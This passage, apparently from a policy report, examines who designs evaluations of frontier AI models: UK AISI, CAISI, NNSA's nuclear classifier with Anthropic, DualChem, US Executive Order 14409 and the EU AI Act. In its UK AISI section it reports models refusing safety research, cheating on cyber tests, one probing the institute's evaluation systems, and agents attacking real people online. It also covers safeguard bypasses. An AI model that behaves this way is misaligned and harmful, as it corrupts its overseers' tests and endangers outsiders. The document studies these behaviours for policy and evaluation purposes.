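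In joint authorship, officials also help make those choices. Outside experts contribute skills that the government lacks, and officials can contribute classified information. However, coordinating two organisations takes money and effort. The government's involvement also varies widely, because it can call itself a co-author whether it argues over every question or only approves a finished draft.

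Thurnherr and colleagues classify four approaches to developing evaluations by who does the work: a government testing body, a government testing body jointly with contracted experts, third parties working independently on grants, or the AI company. Government development offers the most independence and security, but it is expensive and does little to build outside expertise. Grants encourage experiments and let several teams replicate each other's work, but quality control is weaker. Development by the company is cheap and draws on its expertise, but the company has a conflict of interest. Grants may also come from AI companies, in which case a third party's test could involve no public body.

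### Which test needs which designer

To choose among these approaches, Thurnherr and colleagues propose a set of criteria. Their abstract counts nine, while the section that sets them out numbers eight. Four concern the risk:

- the expertise needed to understand it
- the sensitivity of the information involved
- how urgently anyone needs the test
- how strongly each possible designer's incentives favour preventing the harm

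The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model the designers need
- what the test costs to develop
- the technical skill it takes
- how easily someone else could verify that it works

Decision-makers first use the criteria to identify who is able to design the test. They then choose among these candidates by asking who would be fastest, who is independent enough, and whether a public body would notice if the test were bad.

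Thurnherr and colleagues apply this to a test of whether a model would give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. The designers may need classified information to judge the answers. They also need extensive access to the model, because they have to attack it in ways that an ordinary user can't. Few people have the expertise, but some of those who do already work for governments. Some private companies' employees can get security clearances, but developing tests on a large scale with classified material is still difficult for the companies, and impossible with the most sensitive material. The possible harm is very large, and there is little standard practice to check the work against. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that public bodies should develop this test in-house.

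For a study of how much a model helps people who use only unclassified information, Thurnherr and colleagues instead recommend that public bodies fund several third parties, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify. The possible harm is again very large and experts are again scarce, but the designers need no secret information, no great technical skill and, unless the developer plans to release the model's weights, no special access. A model could help in many ways, and nobody knows which matter most, so several teams trying different designs would probably learn more than a single team would. Thurnherr and colleagues assume that such a study is fairly cheap to develop, but running one may not be cheap, as the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues shows.

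Who should design a test therefore depends on secrecy and access to the model more than on the size of the danger, which is high in both cases. Thurnherr and colleagues also caution against exaggerating the need for clearances, because much biological testing concerns ordinary skills such as working out why an experiment failed.

The criteria are less helpful when they conflict. If a harm could occur soon and no good test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues say that whoever can develop one fastest should do so. That will often be the developer, which has the model first, but its incentives make it less suitable. The criteria have no fixed weights and, according to Thurnherr and colleagues, are not detailed enough to settle every case. Joint design can ease this conflict if the company provides early access and engineers while the public body controls the question and the scoring. This only works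 if somebody settles in advance who makes which decisions.

### Writing a test and controlling what it runs on

Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, which covers a test's content, scoring and interpretation, from infrastructure authority, which covers the resources the test depends on. An organisation can have one without the other.

Uhura tests AI models in six African languages. Masakhane, a community of African researchers, designed it by translating two English benchmarks. The team then ran it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' online services, with free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team chose the questions and published its own results, but it could see only the models' inputs and outputs, and it would have had to stop if the companies had withdrawn access.

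Adan and colleagues also divide design authority into framework authority and content authority. Framework authority is the power to decide what counts as harm, which measures and automated scorers to use, and how to analyse the results. Content authority is the power to contribute tasks, data or languages within rules someone else has set. Similarly, a teacher who sends five questions to a national examination board contributes content, but the board still decides the syllabus and the marking scheme.

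Adan and colleagues applied these distinctions to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025. Teams that controlled the design but depended on others for infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The sample is also small and includes only projects with good public documentation. The cases are still a useful warning to governments, because a testing body that writes an excellent test for an unreleased model depends on the developer much as the Uhura team did.

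### Ten institutes in three joint exercises

Adan and colleagues examined whether this division of authority also occurred outside Africa, among richer institutions. They looked at the three joint testing exercises published by the International Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network ran a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten member institutes did in each exercise. The table shows how many exercises each institute had a documented role in, for each kind of role. An institute counts as a designer if it led all or part of an exercise, or contributed something new such as tasks, measures or its own variations on a test.

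| Institute | Designed | Ran models | Led | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the UK (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan and the US (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Korea | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Kenya | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Among the other participants, the division of work didn't follow national wealth. Canada translated material into Cantonese and Farsi, marked answers and wrote analyses, but there is no record that it ran a model. The EU AI Office, a regulator, ran cybersecurity tests in the third exercise, but there is no record that it helped design any of the three exercises.

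These counts come from the network's own reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other members. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders, so what the other members did is unknown. The reports also don't show whether any member wanted to do more, and Canada may have been happy to specialise in languages.

Kenya is the hardest case to classify. In the second exercise, its institute marked the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, it built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools they required. France's was the only other institute outside the leadership to contribute new tasks. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, using its own marking guides, and led the analysis.

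Kenya helped design the exercise by deciding part of what it tested. Its tasks introduced risks that matter in Kenya and that the leaders might well have overlooked. But Kenya did not control the scoring, which weakened its influence over the results. In the third exercise, the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. Random yes-or-no verdicts would disagree half the time. For most kinds of risk, the disagreement was worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A scorer could therefore misjudge a model's answer even when a Kenyan researcher had written a realistic task.

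Adan and colleagues point out that the scorers did worst in the languages of people who had the least control over them, but do not claim that one caused the other. However, helping to lead an exercise evidently doesn't guarantee good scoring in a country's own language. Japan helped to lead the second exercise and ran its own tests, yet the automated scorer there disagreed with reviewers most often in Japanese, at 18.9%.

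As a remedy, Adan and colleagues propose that each participant lead work on at least one type of harm, including its scoring, and have direct access to the models. Participants would also be able to publish separately and reuse what they helped to build. However, ten institutes with ten scoring schemes could not easily compare or combine their results. To avoid this problem, the network could adopt another of their proposals, in which each institute checks the automated scorers in its own language before the exercise begins. This would keep a common framework and still give Kenya some control over how the scorers treated Kiswahili.

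Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published by the network since July 2025. Its members have concentrated on guidance and on papers by individual institutes. One of these papers, from Singapore and listed by UK AISI, is about testing whole AI systems rather than models alone.

### DualChem, a chemistry test from Scale AI and CAISSI

DualChem is a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions, and the first product of a partnership between CAISI, the US government's testing body, and Scale AI, a company that builds tests of AI models. The partnership began in February 2025 under an agreement that lets government and business do research together, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the knowledge they ask for could serve good or harmful purposes. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognise.

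Scale AI said in its announcement of the partnership that the government would create benchmarks and independent organisations would do the technical testing. It suggested that the tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding. But when Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

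Scale seems to have done much of the remaining work. Its research lead worked with CAISSI, experts put the questions together, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale then ran about 30 leading models on the benchmark. The government chose the subject, and Max Fenkell, who heads Scale's policy work, told FedScoop that analysing the findings and making policy were also the government's job. The public account comes almost entirely from Scale's staff and does not make clear how much CAISSI influenced the questions or the scoring. DualChem may have been written jointly, or mostly by Scale at the government's request.

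The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. With 600 questions, chance would move a score by only about four percentage points either way, so the gap between the typical models and the best ones is not due to chance. Scale also found large differences between the models' and experts' judgements of how dangerous each question was. Even when a model identified a question as one that might be dual-use, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

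That last result is probably more useful to a government than the accuracy figures, because it concerns how models behave when a request is ambiguous, which developers could try to change. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from using a model. A model that scores 67% would help a novice who scores 20% without it far more than a novice who scores 60%. The results that FedScoop reports don't compare the models with unaided novices, so they only partly answer the team's question.

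Scale has a commercial interest in the project. In its 2025 announcement, Scale offered to test AI developers' models and let the developers choose whether to share the results with the government. It also argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities of their own. Fenkell now calls DualChem a possible blueprint and says that Scale could build similar tests in any field the government cares about. Alarming findings could increase demand for such tests, while reassuring ones might please developers that use Scale's services. Nothing published suggests that either incentive affected DualChem, but both are good reasons for CAISSI to have its own staff check the questions and rerun some of the models.

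CAISSI chose the subject, which provides some protection because Scale could not steer the project towards a field that suited its customers. The questions are also held out. This helps keep the test valid but prevents independent chemists from examining it, so the public has to rely on the two organisations that produced it.

### Recognising dangerous nuclear queries

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, has worked directly with Anthropic. In April 2024 its experts began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether the model would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. The programme later added Claude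 3.5 Sonnet.

The two organisations then built a safeguard together, a classifier that tries to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It was announced on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Neither organisation could have designed a good test of the classifier alone, because Anthropic had no access to the classified knowledge and NNSA could not look through the private conversations of Anthropic's users.

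They solved this by exchanging material that both were allowed to see. NNSA used its red teaming to write a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share with Anthropic, which turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic also used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial test prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts, NNSA checked whether they were labeled correctly, Anthropic made improvements, and they repeated the process.

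NNSA had the kind of authority that Kenya lacked. It defined what counted as dangerous and checked the scoring, while Anthropic wrote most of the test material and controlled the system under test. The arrangement also seems to be an exception to the rule that tests involving secrets belong inside government. NNSA shaped a privately run test without revealing its secrets, because it could turn part of what it knew into a list that was safe to share. That may not be possible for every danger. The list may also omit some of the most sensitive warning signs, and Anthropic would have no way of knowing.

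In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its verdicts were correct overall. These figures reveal something about the test itself. Since every error was a missed dangerous prompt, the share of dangerous prompts in the test must have been

(1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

or about 73%. In real use, almost all conversations about nuclear matters are harmless, so the overall accuracy there could be quite different.

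False alarms matter much more when danger is rare. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 nuclear conversations are dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Of 10,000 conversations, it would catch nine or ten dangerous ones and flag about 100 harmless ones. The preliminary test could easily have missed a problem of this size. If it had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would make no errors on 80 harmless prompts about 45% of the time.

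The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic applied it to a portion of its real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some people who were only discussing those events. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught deliberately dangerous queries from the company's own red teamers, who did not know that it was running. However, Anthropic gave no accuracy figures for real conversations, and NNSA had checked the classifier only on artificial ones.

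Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic objection. She calls Anthropic's promise "security theater" and argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a strong objection to any claim that the classifier stops the model from leaking classified information. It is weaker if a model can help by collecting and explaining public material, the danger that Thurnherr and colleagues describe in biology. After a year of red teaming, NNSA should have a good idea which view is closer to the truth, but Anthropic's account includes no results from that work, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

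Anthropic promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so they could build similar classifiers with NNSA. But in early 2026 the company refused to let the military use its models without restrictions, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. By March, the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September the company lost a court challenge to that label (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA's help, but it would lack access to the classified knowledge needed to update the list of warning signs.

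## Tests that government bodies design themselves

In Anthropic's work with NNSA, officials defined the danger, but Anthropic wrote most of the test material. A government that also wants to write the material and choose the scoring and comparisons needs its own testers and access to a model. The UK and the US both employ testers, but neither UK AISI nor CAISI can make a developer hand over an unreleased model. They can test a model before release only if the developer agrees.

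### From an agreement to a result

In October 2024, UK AISI described its procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Some of the priorities and durations have probably changed since then.

UK AISI first chooses a risk, favouring harms that could be very large, that government has special knowledge of, and that others are not already testing. Staff trace the steps by which a model could contribute to the harm and write tasks to cover them. If the likely culprit is a novice, the prompts should read as if a novice wrote them, and UK AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. Staff also try the tasks on people and on public models to get a baseline for new models.

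Most of the design work happens before the new model arrives. Staff write the tasks and scoring rules and draft the report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers then review the package. UK AISI calls this preregistration. The final prompts and settings depend on the model, so for those the institute registers only its method for finding them.

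The developer then provides access. UK AISI asks for both the version the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also wants to turn safeguards on and off, train the model further, talk to the developer's engineers and see the developer's own test results. Those results help testers notice when they have not drawn out the model's full abilities, though testers who match the developer's score may be tempted to stop there. UK AISI also wants a guarantee that the developer will not log the tests, because the developer could otherwise record the secret questions, which would then no longer be held-out data.

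Time is short once testing begins, so UK AISI planned three tiers of tests. The first is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report. If it reveals a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another one to two weeks on hand-written prompts, new attacks on the safeguards and some expert red teaming. If the second tier produces alarming findings, the third adds several weeks of full red teaming and sometimes a study with human participants.

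The weakness of this plan is that a model must look worrying in a cheap test to get an expensive one. Suppose the automated tests flag 80% of models that have a dangerous new ability, and the next tier confirms 90% of those. The share of dangerous models that reach the full examination is

0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

or 72%, however good the full examination is. These rates are invented, and UK AISI regarded the real ones as an open scientific question. It was also considering doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model to gain time. The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview suggests a danger in this.

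UK AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before a model is released, while the developer can still fix any problems. It does not certify models as safe, because it considered the science too immature. It also avoids revealing its full methods to developers, which protects the tests but makes it harder for developers to check findings they dispute.

### What UK AISI has found

By December 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools the results to show trends and does not rank companies. For chemistry and biology, the institute used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. Experts, mostly with doctorates, scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. The best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts in relative terms, which in biology means a score of about 61%.

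UK AISI marks laboratory protocols written by models on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means something essential is missing. It also sent selected protocols to a real laboratory to find out whether the ones that scored well would work. This check makes the scores more believable as a measure of practical help, and few developers' question sets get one.

In another study, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds can make a difference sound larger than probabilities do. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this ratio would mean that 54% of the AI group did. That is still a large difference, and larger than the one Hong and colleagues found when novices had to do the laboratory work themselves.

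The institute found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. For some kinds of malicious request, however, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier. Feedback from government testers may have contributed to this difference, but the comparison covers only two models, and developers have other reasons to improve their safeguards.

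More recent work covers what models tend to do as well as what they can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with the research. A test that looked only for sabotage would have missed these refusals, which would be a problem for a company that relied on the models for safety work.

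In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. Cheating, such as looking up answers online, can inflate a model's score. UK AISI's published rates are lower bounds, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. One model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems during a task that staff had set up wrongly and that had no solution.

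A week after that announcement, a test caused a more serious incident. On 28 July UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in configurations the companies do not sell. UK AISI found no resulting harm, and one targeted developer rejected an agent's malicious code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute then searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour and began adding live monitoring and tighter network controls.

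A government that designs its own tests is therefore also responsible for containing them. The institute chose to connect a model with few safeguards to the internet, and was responsible for the mistake. But an in-house team can also quickly turn a surprise into a new test. By 28 September, UK AISI had published an evaluation of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people depend on. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

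### CAISI's agreements and its forty evaluations

The American testing body works in much the same way but publishes less. On 5 May 2026 the body, then still called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Microsoft began a separate collaboration with UK AISI on the same day.

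Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or missing safeguards. Experts from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The agreements also allow work in classified settings. CAISI can therefore run tests that depend on secrets, which Thurnherr and colleagues say public bodies should develop in-house.

CAISI said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that developers had not yet released. This shows that companies cooperate, but the count is hard to interpret further because it could mean 40 models or repeated tests of a few, and CAISI gave no results in the announcement. CAISI also said that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements" but did not name any.

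The earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, however, and in July UK AISI published the conclusion that the model trailed the leading closed American ones. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). An official with access to CAISI's findings may now know a great deal about a model that the public knows only from the developer's system card.

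### Executive Order 14409

Within a month of the May agreements, the president gave a different agency the leading role in judging cyber capabilities. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces the change to April, when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws. This alarmed some federal officials, and the White House, which had opposed most safety measures, changed its position.

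President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 required the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) to set up a system for testing advanced models within 60 days. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

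The system has a voluntary part and a classified part, which is a "benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The departments must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

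Those words could refer to the threshold or to the decision that a particular model has reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* treats both as the director's responsibility and criticises that combination. The list of bodies that the director must consult about the determination omits NIST, to which CAISI belonged, although the section as a whole gives the Commerce Department a consultative role through NIST. CAISI, which has completed more than 40 evaluations, therefore has no guaranteed say on the threshold.

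The voluntary part is a framework that the departments must design "with AI developers". It has to let developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to help protect critical infrastructure

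The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which could be well before the public does. They are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government a model for three days would still comply with the order.

Even 30 days is short for the kind of testing UK AISI has described. Its first two tiers, run one after the other, would take two to four weeks, leaving 2 to 16 days for a third tier that needs several weeks. The NSA could save time by preparing its tests in advance and running several at once, and automated cyber tests are faster than laboratory studies. But if the first results were alarming, the testers would probably need more time than developers are asked to give them under the order.

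The order does not authorise the government to require a licence or other permission before a developer releases a model. It also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the order's threshold, so testing it would depend on agreements such as CAISI's.

The Congressional Research Service warns that this voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The order also provides no new money for the benchmarks. The advantage of the approach is speed, since the government can change the test without new legislation. Because the test is classified, it can also use what the NSA knows about real attacks.

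### The framework of August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that on 4 August officials presented the framework to those companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* instead reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not seen details before that meeting. Both accounts could be accurate if the draft differed much from the final text.

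The White House has not published the framework, so what outsiders know comes mostly from unnamed people who attended the meetings. They told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term. A closed model is one whose developer does not release its weights, the numbers that make it work. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that officials from several agencies would take part in the review, keep the models in high-security environments and log who had access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions, which should make the results more relevant but leaves less time to act on them.

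The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. In 2026, UK AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, an ability that leads to a secret review of a closed model could be available to anyone in an open model less than a year later. Testers can examine an open model without the developer's permission, but only after release, when nobody can recall it.

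Much remains undisclosed even to the companies involved. Officials did not let attendees at the August meeting photograph or scan the document, so attendees have had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). A month later, companies still did not know how to start the process, who would examine their models or which models qualified. One of Axios' sources said the definition amounted to the government telling companies that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) lists other unknowns, including the choice of trusted partners and whether they might include foreign governments. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

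The secrecy is partly a choice, since the order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that unclassified material need not be broadcast to everyone. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should keep its tests secret but argues that it should publish what triggers a review. Export controls have worked this way for decades, giving companies public limits, such as encryption key length or processor speed, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

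The best argument against publishing the threshold is that companies might design models to stay just below it. This would be a serious problem if the threshold were a single benchmark score, which a developer could lower by training a model to refuse the tasks. It would be less serious for a rough screen based on computing power or general ability, used only to decide when a company should contact the government. The order relies on developers to make first contact, but a company that does not know the threshold cannot reliably tell when to ask for a review, so secrecy could cause the NSA to miss models it wants to see. In August a top official said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to the headline of Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

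In the autumn, the White House added another voluntary arrangement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies commit to hiring an independent auditor or evaluator to check their controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a test method. The companies will meet to work out standards themselves, so outsiders will do more of the checking but industry will still control the design.

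### NIST's tests with held-out data

In July 2026, another part of NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that also keeps its test material secret but publishes the results. Outside organisations supply the data, and developers volunteer their models. NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral host.

A data provider submits a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. NIST supplies the infrastructure, metrics and scoring. Developers submit models without seeing the data. NIST then publishes each model's name, score and margin of uncertainty on a leaderboard. Any developer that accepts the rules can enter, and NIST tests models in the order they arrive.

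The programme began with three tests and results from a single example model. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the details:

| Test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

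None of these tests measures a dangerous capability, but their designers can run many more trials than the designers of a simulated cyberattack can. If a model made errors on 10% of 10,000 independent genome trials, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points. UK AISI's simulated networks are closer to the harm that worries governments, but each attempt takes so much computing that running thousands of them would cost far more than running thousands of genome trials.

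NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will do as well on new data and tasks, and state that a result is not an endorsement. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tests and to handle sensitive but unclassified government data. The same method could then cover some safety risks, but a public leaderboard would suit them less well, because a ranking of models by how much they help with a cyberattack would be useful to attackers choosing a model as well as to policymakers.

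### Who decides on release

These arrangements give different parts of the design to government, and in all of them the developer still formally decides whether to release its model.

| Arrangement | Decided by government | Decided by the developer | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI testing | Risks, tasks, scoring, elicitation | Whether to share an unreleased model, which version, when to release it | Selected results, without details of high-risk tasks |
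| CAISI agreements | What to test and how | The same | The number of evaluations and a few results |
| Order 14409 | Benchmarks and threshold for cyber capabilities | Whether to take part, when to release | The order, but not the threshold or framework |
| NIST's AITE | Metrics, scoring, which outside datasets to accept | Whether to submit a model, when to release it | All scores, with model names |

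Under the order, the government alone decides what the test contains, but companies helped write the terms on which the government gets access. In the vocabulary of Adan and colleagues, the NSA has design authority but shares infrastructure authority with the companies it is testing. In theory, a developer that disliked a result could end its cooperation and release the model anyway.

Anthropic's experience in June 2026 suggests that this freedom is less secure than it looks. On 9 June, a week after the president signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive work. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June it applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either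 model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic disagreed about how serious the finding was. It tested less capable models, including some from other companies, and found that many could identify the same software flaws, so in its view the bypass had given attackers nothing new. The disagreement was partly about the point of comparison, because whether the safeguards failed is a separate question from whether the failure added to the danger. Anthropic had a strong interest in the second question, but that question also matters more for public safety.

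The company nevertheless worked with the government to add a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension began.

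This is good evidence that government involvement can lead a developer to change a model's safeguards, but weaker evidence that government tests can. Amazon found the problem, the pressure came from export controls, and CAISI checked the repair. Anthropic also promised to give the government more early access to its models and safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for the tests. These promises should improve the tests, but they also make the government more reliant on resources that the company could withdraw.

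The order's bar on licensing did not prevent any of this, because it only rules out reading Section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme. Another clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said afterwards that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. De Mooy says this restriction lasted two weeks and suggests that companies went along because resisting would have been worse for them.

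Neither the government nor the industry had an agreed standard for when a bypass is bad enough to justify such measures. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. If officials adopt that scale, they will be using a test written by AI companies to decide whether to take those companies' models off the market.

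## Regulators with legal power to evaluate models

The US government pressured Anthropic over Fable 5 through export controls, which were made for other purposes, while the European Union has a law written for AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that build general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it.

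Companies do most of the testing under the EU AI Act, and a Code of Practice describes what good testing involves. Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own evaluation if a company's information is insufficient or a serious risk appears.

### What the Code leaves to companies

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable models must address "systemic risks", which include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). The Code of Practice is not binding, but companies can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until technical standards exist (Future of Life Institute, *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*). Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New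 AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

That chapter, published in July 2025, sets standards for evaluations without prescribing their content. Companies must use state-of-the-art methods, but they can choose among question sets, benchmarks, red teaming, uplift studies, simulations and other methods. They must also do some open-ended testing, which may reveal abilities that nobody thought to look for. Their results should be valid and reproducible. They must match the elicitation efforts of malicious actors and guard against a model that underperforms on purpose.

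These standards can rule out some bad tests. A developer that gave its model only one attempt at each cyberattack task, as California's SB 53 permits, would have trouble defending that limit under the Code. But the Code sets no minimum number of attempts. The developer also defines the levels of risk it will accept and explains them to the AI Office. It therefore keeps most of the authority over the design, including the threshold, and the AI Office mainly judges its reasons afterwards.

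Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders test the model, and must give them adequate access, information and time. The chapter makes an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks and not create materially different dangers. A signatory is also excused if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

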